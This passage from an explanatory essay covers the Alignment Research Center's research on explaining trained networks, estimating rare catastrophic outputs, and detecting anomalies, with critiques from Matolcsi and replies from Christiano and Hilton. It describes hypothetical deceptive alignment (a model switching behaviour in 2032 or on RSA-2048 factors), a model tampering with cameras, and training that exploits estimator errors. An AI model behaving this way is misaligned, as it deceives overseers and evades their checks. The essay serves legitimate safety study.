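Cumulant propagation isn't enough here because a few low-order cumulants describe f well only when it is close to normal, and training can produce a v for which it isn't. Suppose σ is ReLU and training makes f close to 1 on half of the inputs and close to −1 on the other half, as it might for a yes-or-no question. Then f has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, like a standard normal variable. An estimator that uses only these three numbers puts the average output at 0.399, but the true average is 0.5. Including the fourth cumulant, which is −2, raises the estimate only to 0.432.

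ARC's alternative is to describe f itself. A polynomial of high degree in the inputs approximates f well, and ARC writes this polynomial in terms of Hermite polynomials. The degree-2 coefficients form a square matrix, the degree-3 coefficients form a cube of numbers, and so on. We can compute every cumulant of f from these tables. For example, if f has only degree-2 terms, with a symmetric coefficient matrix A, then

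variance = 2 × the sum of A_ij A_ji,
third cumulant = 8 × the sum of A_ij A_jk A_ki,

where the sums run over all values of the indices. If f has terms of every degree, the sums have infinitely many parts.

The advice consists of the tables. As long as the estimator's budget is less than N runs of the network, the tables it needs fit within the permitted advice length. They are also easy to update, because f is a weighted sum with weights v. When a training step changes v₁, each table changes in proportion to the change in v₁, by a factor that depends only on w₁ and σ. The Alignment Research Center believes that an explaining program can learn the tables while gradient descent trains v.

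The remaining step is to add up the infinite sums. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to do this by brute force. If it is merely large, ARC needs a faster way to add the parts and a way to recognise which are too small to matter. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this, but no solution.

ARC describes this setting as fairly narrow. It leaves out deeper networks, networks that train both layers, hidden layers about as wide as the input, and inputs that aren't normally distributed. Depth may be a problem in its own right. In the discussion under *ARC progress update matching sampling*, one participant notes that trained deep networks don't have vanishing gradients, where early layers influence the output less as depth increases. Methods that rely on this effect could not count on it in practice.

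### The inductive step

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the results on random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that takes good advice for the current weights, along with one step of gradient descent, and returns good advice for the new weights. Applying it at every step of training would produce an explanation of the final network. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

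For the network with a trained last layer, the inductive step is the rule for updating the tables. For networks in general, ARC suspects that the advice should specify which high-order cumulants to track, but ARC has no algorithm for identifying them.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests describing a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. The idea comes from Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness. Suppose a layer has 256 × 256 weights, and each weight W_ij is a random number plus u_i v_j, where u and v are lists of 256 numbers each. The two lists contain 512 numbers in total, compared with 65,536 weights. If the structured part is strong, it correlates large groups of neurons and makes their joint cumulants large. But once the advice supplies u and v, the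 rest of the layer is random, and the existing method was designed for random weights.

Gradient descent produces patterns like this. Each step on a single example changes every weight W_ij by the product of a number for i and a number for j, so 512 numbers describe the whole change to this layer. But the advice can't simply list all the changes, because after 128 steps the list would be as long as the weights themselves, and training usually takes far more steps. The inductive step would therefore have to summarise the old changes as it added new ones, without losing any structure that affects the estimate.

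The Alignment Research Center doesn't think the suggestion works exactly as stated. A network could begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights, and the output would determine what the network did. Structure in that output might not show up in any short description of the weights, so the advice would need to describe the output instead.

### What an explanation has to cover

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that anyone can find such explanations for real models. He wrote the essay discussed earlier, in which he asks whether "Obama" following "Barack" needs an explanation. ARC supported him in publishing it, although he had become very sceptical of ARC's plans.

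One of his objections is that the explanation would have to cover nearly everything. Developers first train a language model mainly to predict the next word, and only later to behave in particular ways. An explanation developed alongside the model during training must therefore start with why the model predicts text well, and be general enough to extend, with a little more work, to any behaviour we later care about.

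Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, because a little further training can turn a model's general abilities into specific ones, but he finds the prospect daunting. In practice, if a company only retrains a base model that it built years ago, the explaining program can't observe the original training, and ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

Hilton replied that he basically agreed about how ambitious the plan is but still thought the target was promising. He thought ARC should prioritize identifying concrete points of disagreement and testing them. He also argued that, even without the full plan, a theory of heuristic arguments that convincingly applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, for the same reason that fully interpreting networks would be.

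Matolcsi also objects that the search for an explanation might run out of compute before it reaches the facts that reveal deception, as in the example of the apples and the Moon. At the time, ARC expected to give the search a budget equal to some percentage of the training compute, along with a loss function that scored explanations. The search would explain the easiest and most important things first.

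Another commenter suggested that gradient descent already solves this problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from a theory, but it learns a good balance by reducing its loss, and the search for an explanation could do the same. Matolcsi replied that a model needs only to predict well, and a simple model that does so may still be deceptive. The search would have to explain deception reliably, even where it made no difference to the model's performance, without also explaining other things that make no difference. He could not see what kind of loss function would do this.

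ARC considered using a catastrophe detector, a slow but reliable program that classifies actions as catastrophic or not. ARC would trace the detector's outputs back through the model and explain only the parts of the model that affect them. Matolcsi thought this might make the problem easier in theory, but says that ARC had no actual plan for the tracing.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan is to find a single explanation of everything the model has learned, so there is no effort to divide up. Under *Returning to ARC*, he adds that ARC wants to handle larger models by using more compute, not by leaving out detail, and that it is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

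This removes the choice that worried Matolcsi, but it makes his first objection harder to answer. Under the old plan, an incomplete explanation might have been enough if it covered the parts that mattered. Now ARC has to explain everything the model has learned, and it can't yet do that for a network with 432 weights.

### Facts that the weights can't supply

Some of what a model does depends on facts about the world, which Matolcsi calls empirical regularities. They include facts about people and places that the model picks up from its training text, and the behaviour of the tools it uses. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to cover why the Python interpreter works, and if it searches the internet, the explanation has to cover what is on the internet. Matolcsi thinks ARC's project is most likely to fail on this problem, and says his colleagues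 tended to postpone other hard questions until they had solved it.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer was that the explanation should contain as much knowledge as the model does. He never understood how that would work, because ARC also wanted to explain the model's actual success, not the model's beliefs about its success.

He and Hilton discussed whether ARC could avoid the problem. Hilton first suggested that ARC could work on formal explanations without resolving it. After talking to others, he decided that no realistic application could avoid it, if only because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The only exception they came up with was estimating the chance of a formally defined disaster on formally defined inputs, which they didn't find very compelling. Hilton thought empirical regularities were no harder than the rest of the project and would become more concrete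 once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he agreed that the two were worth studying in parallel to some extent.

By 2026, Christiano thought that ARC had a clear line between what it should explain and what it could learn from samples. ARC had previously expected to treat some facts about a computation as unexplained regularities, such as the chess rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns. This left room for Matolcsi's worry that ARC could treat a model's good behaviour the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to learn facts from samples only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution. In Christiano's example, if a chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, the estimator should predict this more accurately than someone could by playing a number of games. ARC couldn't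 attribute a failure here to regularities in the data.

ARC plans to learn a statistical description of the environment from data, then take it as given when analysing the model. Christiano accepts that ARC still has to choose which facts about the environment to learn, and proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. Gradient descent changes the model only to reduce that loss, so he expects these facts to include everything the model could have learned about its environment.

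ARC gives a simple example of how this could work. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with a known variance and an unknown mean, and we have T samples. We can estimate the mean from the samples, then calculate the model's average output from its weights. If the output is 1 for inputs above the true mean and 0 otherwise, this estimate has a squared error of about 0.16/T, compared with 0.25/T for averaging the model's outputs on the T samples. If the output is 1 only for inputs at least three standard deviations above the mean, the error is about 69 times smaller than that of averaging.

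The gain depends on the inputs being normally distributed. If the true distribution has a longer tail, the calculated probability of the rare output could be far too low, and more samples wouldn't correct it. The distribution of questions people ask a chatbot is much harder to describe than a normal distribution. ARC says it has spent very little time on these problems, though it thinks they have become well-defined technical questions.

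Matolcsi raises a related difficulty about agents. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. An explanation of what an AI system does may need similar steps, since the system may rely on people or other AI systems. But if the whole explanation is that a competent AI wants the security cameras to show a diamond, we can't tell whether it is protecting the diamond or tampering with the cameras. Christiano agrees that if a model builds another AI system to do the job, we should be uncertain whether the new one can be trusted. He says ARC's methods are meant for aligning the systems it can analyse, with no guarantee about any systems those go on to build.

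### Christiano's two bets

The first of the two bets in *Returning to ARC* is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Christiano thinks this one is very likely to be right. He gives the examples of simulated billiard balls that are more often on one side of the table when they were expected to spread evenly, and a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when it was expected to work 1% of the time. Researchers have eventually understood such surprises in essentially every case. He expects neural networks to be no different in kind, only much more complicated.

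Matolcsi considers this plausible but dubious. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC looked for a simple argument for it and found none. The presumption of independence suggests that it is false. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly half of their places about 8% of the time, and a table of size 100 has 4,950 pairs of rows. There are 2^10,000 ways to fill such a table, so if the pairs are treated as independent, the expected number of valid tables is about 2^(−8,000). Yet tables of size 100 do exist, because there are algebraic methods for building them in many sizes. If the conjecture is true, ARC's principle implies that there is a reason nobody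 has found, and Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on.

Christiano's other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives it less than even odds. In support, he points out that mathematicians both found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so it might also find the explanations, if we knew how to set up the search. The history of mathematics is only partial evidence for this, because people tend to notice patterns they have some hope of understanding, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss. AlgZoo doesn't settle the matter either. People have put far more effort into explaining a network with 432 weights than it takes to train one, but the bet is about automated search for explanations, and nobody has such a search to compare.

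One reader wrote that this sounded like a bet on P = NP, and Christiano replied that it isn't really related. If P = NP, we could quickly find the answer to any problem whose answers are quick to check. ARC's bet covers only phenomena that some search has already found, and the explaining program has access to the steps of that search.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He defines success as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, with methods that work for models trained on real-world data. The explanations must also be good enough to answer questions that sampling can't, when those questions should be easy for someone who understood the model. The 10% estimate is well below his odds for the second bet, which fits with the extra requirements and the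 deadline.

When Matolcsi worked at ARC, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. He puts it at about 0%. He admits that this may sound overconfident, and that he holds this view partly because, given the stakes, any higher number would oblige him to return to ARC. He expects the research to produce some useful technique, and says he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

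## Using explanations to find rare failures and anomalies

If ARC learns to explain trained networks, it wants to use the explanations to "detect and address misalignment", as Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC*. A model is misaligned if it pursues something its developers didn't intend. The first use, low probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never did so in testing. The second, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to flag when a running model gets a good result for an unfamiliar reason.

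### Estimating a rare failure

Low probability estimation starts with a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not. The Alignment Research Center suggests building one from several copies of a strong language model, which together investigate whether the output is suspicious. If M is the model and D is a probability distribution over inputs, the chance of a catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) for x drawn from D. Developers would then do two things at once:

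1. change D to raise this average, so that D concentrates on inputs where the model is likely to fail;
2. change M to lower it.

This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. Here they search for a whole distribution of inputs instead of single ones. A model smarter than C could learn to fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem. But even if C were a perfect detector, sampling would almost always give an average of zero when catastrophes are rare.

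ARC's example of how an explanation could help is a detector that returns 1 only if the output meets three conditions. Suppose we know from the structure of C, M and D that the three conditions are independent, and that each holds with probability one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in all. At a million runs per second, that is three seconds instead of 32,000 years. (A million runs would show each condition only about once, so a precise answer needs perhaps a hundred times more, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.)

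The explanation contributes the claim that the conditions are independent. If each later condition instead had a 1% chance of holding once the one before it held, the true probability would be 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times higher than independence implies. Sampling would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because 3 million runs would probably include no output that meets even two of the conditions.

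Hilton gives an example closer to what ARC fears, a hypothetical model that works out what year it is on every input. Before 2032 it behaves exactly as its developers want, and from 2032 on it behaves completely differently. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. To trigger the bad behaviour in a test, someone would have to write documents that convincingly appear to come from 2032, and a capable model could spot a wrong detail, such as an implausible president.

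With a good estimator, the testers don't need to write a convincing document. They can randomize the details they are unsure of and hope that a few of the resulting documents would convince the model. If four details each had a one in a thousand chance of looking right, only one document in 10¹² would work, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. An estimator that examined the network might find a few neurons that each respond to one detail, and show that the bad behaviour follows if they all fire at once. Developers could then train the model against that behaviour without ever having seen it.

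### Experiments on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate these probabilities for transformers with one, two and four layers. The Alignment Research Center's post about the same experiments, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment.

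As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, the experiments used the event that a model gave its highest score to one particular token (a word or word fragment), such as "tree". The inputs came from eight fixed distributions, each producing strings of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities, and chose tokens whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had enough compute for only about 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss the event entirely.

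They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens exactly when the last token is "oak", which has probability 10⁻⁶. If we draw "oak" half the time instead, half of the samples are hits. Each hit counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the average comes out at 10⁻⁶, as it should. Wu and Hilton found suitable distributions in two ways:

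- One method raises the probability of each token, separately at each position, according to how much the model's gradients suggest that it favours the target.
- The other moves from input to input by swapping tokens, and uses the gradients to propose swaps. It borrows the proposals from a method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

Activation extrapolation instead uses the activations at the network's last hidden layer. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on n random inputs and splits each input's activations into two parts, a and b. Part a is the component along one direction linked to the target token, and b is everything else. If the two parts are independent, any a could have occurred with any b, so n inputs give n² combinations. With 100,000 inputs there are 10 billion combinations, enough to see a one-in-a-billion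 event about ten times. For each b, the model outputs the target token when a lies in a certain range. Sorting the a's lets QLD count how many fall in that range without checking every combination.

A simpler version fitted a normal distribution to the activations, but it missed the tails, which matter most for rare events. The last method, a baseline, predicted a constant.

Importance sampling did best, QLD came second, and the normal fit and the constant did worst. Matolcsi calls the paper a negative result for ARC's methods, since the approach based on the presumption of independence did worse than a search over inputs. Hilton accepts that such searches work better for now, but adds that QLD used only the last layer, whereas the methods ARC hopes for would use the structure of every layer.

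### Changing the score

The ranking of the methods depends on how we score them, according to Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton used a measure called the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalises underestimates more heavily. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and importance sampling returns zero whenever its search finds no input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve, but fitting it required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

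Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = p to t = q.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, the loss is the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. In tests on the same models and distributions without the fitted curve, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

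They also introduced a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. An activation's score is the target token's margin over the most likely other token, and the event happens when this margin is above zero. The method draws activations from a fitted distribution, discards those scoring below a cutoff, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting any fall below the cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach an event of probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

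When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the application, and that a method that overestimates may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic risks.

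The evidence is limited. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens were estimated from about four hits each, so they are uncertain by almost 50%. The new method may find activations that no real input produces. By ARC's later rule, neither QLD nor the new method is mechanistic, because both infer the distribution of activations from sampled inputs.

Parulekar and Liu also describe work by others on more realistic outputs. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by altering its activations to make such answers more common, then correcting for the change with importance sampling. Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to predict how the risk grows with the number of prompts in deployment. ARC went back to simpler networks. By 2026 its cumulant propagation could estimate probabilities a hundred times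 smaller than sampling could with similar compute, but only for networks with random weights.

### Whose probabilities?

A low probability estimate can be badly wrong if it misdescribes the inputs. Matolcsi imagines an explanation showing that a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. In 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³, or about one in 125 billion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. This correlation comes from how people behave, so analyzing the model's weights need not reveal it.

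According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, its weights must store this correlation, and a full explanation would include it. If it hasn't, it can't use the correlation to plan a catastrophe. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it makes the estimates much less useful for ordinary failures. For example, a chatbot that sometimes turns hostile probably contains no information about how often users will provoke it.

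Matolcsi also doubts that the standard has a clear meaning. He tried hard to understand it during his year at ARC, but says he still can't explain what it means to know a probability as well as the model does. It could mean extracting the odds that a scheming model uses in its own plans. But those odds are in the model's activations when it makes the plan, and Matolcsi doesn't see how analysing a distribution of inputs would help to find them. Extracting them would bring ARC back to its older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to reveal what it knows when it may not do so on its own.

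His main worry is that the estimates may be impossible to make. He asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a vast number of ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. ARC says it doesn't need precise answers to such questions, again because it only has to match what the model itself has learned.

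So far, ARC's methods require an input distribution with an explicit formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists handling inputs known only from examples as a key open challenge. Board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments are easier because their rules define the inputs.

### Training on the estimate

Developers could also use the estimate only as a quantity to minimize. They would choose the distribution themselves, so it wouldn't have to match real use. Matolcsi considers this promising and thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful. ARC's version, mechanistic training, runs gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the loss instead of on the loss over sampled examples.

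Suppose a model's ordinary loss is about 2, and a dangerous event with probability 10⁻⁹ has a loss of 10¹⁰. The event adds 10 to the average loss, so avoiding it matters more than everything else the model does. But a training run on ten million examples has only a 1% chance of including it. Otherwise, training provides no information about the event, and the model may do nothing to avoid it. An estimate within 30% of the true probability would put the event's contribution to the average loss between 7 and 13 at every step, and its gradient would show which weights to change.

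Sampling misses events too rare to appear in the sample, while a mechanistic estimate misses structure that its advice leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore expects mechanistic training to produce models that generalize very differently from those trained on samples, even if it is no more efficient overall. A model trained on a mechanistic estimate might use some of its capacity to avoid rare disasters and perform worse on ordinary inputs as a result. This would matter most if the disasters became more common after deployment, as in the 2032 example. ARC also hopes that good estimates would reveal deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaved well on every training input.

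There is still little evidence for this. In ARC's test, a small network learned to imitate a random one, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. ARC's paper also cites Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used a similar method to train small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. They summarised the images of each class by statistics such as means and covariances, which is one way to turn examples into a distribution that an estimator can use. Neither experiment tested whether the resulting models avoid rare failures.

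Training against an estimate also rewards the model for exploiting the estimator's mistakes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁴, and the estimator treats them as independent and correctly estimates the chance of catastrophe at 10⁻¹². Training then makes each condition ten times rarer, but also makes them always occur together. The estimate falls to 10⁻¹⁵, while the true probability rises to 10⁻⁵. To prevent this, the explaining program would have to detect the new correlation as it formed, which is one reason ARC wants to update the advice at every training step.

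Some triggers are so rare that even a perfect estimate wouldn't help. Matolcsi cites Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Computers may one day be powerful enough to factor it, but until then testers can include the factors in a distribution only by luck, and a random guess at a 1,024-bit factor is right with probability around 10⁻³⁰⁸. The estimated probability of failure would be so small that training would have almost nothing to reduce, and the estimator's other errors would hide it. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this case needs a more sophisticated method, but hasn't proposed one.

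Hilton's talk suggests that it might help to define a distribution by a property of its inputs, such as hashing to a long string of zeros, even when testers can't produce any of those inputs. Testers could similarly ask how the model behaves on inputs that contain two large numbers whose product is RSA-2048. An estimator that could reason about this distribution might find that the catastrophe is certain. But testers would have to think of the right property first, and nobody has shown that an estimator can work with distributions like this.

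Matolcsi thinks that choosing the distribution is hard even in less extreme cases. The attacker has to describe realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without knowing any particular input on which it does. When someone raised the same point at Hilton's talk, Hilton suggested leaving uncertain details random, as in the 2032 example. That still requires the testers to suspect that the date matters.

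### Detecting a different reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need anyone to predict the trigger. It checks each input as it arrives, in three steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the model gets good results and people are confident that nothing is wrong.
2. Find an explanation of why the results on these inputs are good.
3. For each new input with a good result, check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If not, raise an alarm before anyone acts on the output.

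Suppose a model's job is to protect a diamond, and a good result means that the security cameras show the diamond in place. This happens whenever two numbers inside the model, a and b, add up to more than 1. On the trusted inputs, a is about 3 and b varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the explanation for the good result is that a is large. On a new input, a is 0.2 and b is 3. The cameras still show the diamond, but b is only noise in the explanation, and noise would have to be eight standard deviations above its mean to bring the sum to 1, so the detector raises an alarm. Perhaps a measures how well the model guards the diamond, and b measures how much it tampers with the cameras.

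The detector's obvious weakness is false alarms. Suppose instead that b is a legitimate way of handling an unusual kind of burglary that comes up once in 50,000 inputs. A trusted set of 10,000 inputs would have an 82% chance of containing no such case, and the detector would then flag the first one it received. A service with a million requests a day would get about 20 false alarms a day from this one skill, and a large model has many unusual skills. People could review the alarms and add the harmless cases to the trusted set, but they would have to judge for themselves whether b is guarding or tampering, which the detector was supposed to help them do.

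An explanation that covers too much causes the opposite error, a missed anomaly. ARC now wants a single explanation of everything a model has learned. If the model has learned to tamper with cameras, that explanation would cover the tampering, which would then not look anomalous. The detector would have to use only the parts of the explanation that the trusted inputs require. Even those parts may be too general. Matolcsi's earlier objection was that "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains guarding the diamond and tampering with the cameras equally well.

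Matolcsi nevertheless has more hope for anomaly detection than for low probability estimation. He thinks it could produce useful techniques to combine with other safety methods, though he doesn't expect it to solve alignment in the worst case. ARC has recently put more emphasis on estimation. When it explained in 2025 why its estimates should be mechanistic, it mentioned anomaly detection as one reason but based its argument on estimating rare events.

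### Accurate or checkable

Mechanistic training needs accurate explanations, but ARC argues that they don't have to be verifiable, because the developer runs the explaining program during training. However, the estimates have to stay accurate for the networks that result from training against them, not just for networks trained in the ordinary way.

A developer who uses an estimate to decide whether to release a model is in a similar position. But a regulator who reads that estimate would need an explanation that a program can check or a way to repeat the training, because the advice might be false.

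Anomaly detection needs more than an accurate estimate. If accurate, the advice "the cameras show the diamond on 99.99% of trusted inputs" would let an estimator return the right average. But it doesn't mention a or b, so it can't be used to distinguish a new input where the model guards the diamond from one where it tampers with the cameras. The detector needs claims that a program can test on each input, such as "a is greater than 1". These claims don't have to be proved for every input, because the detector is meant to flag inputs where they fail.
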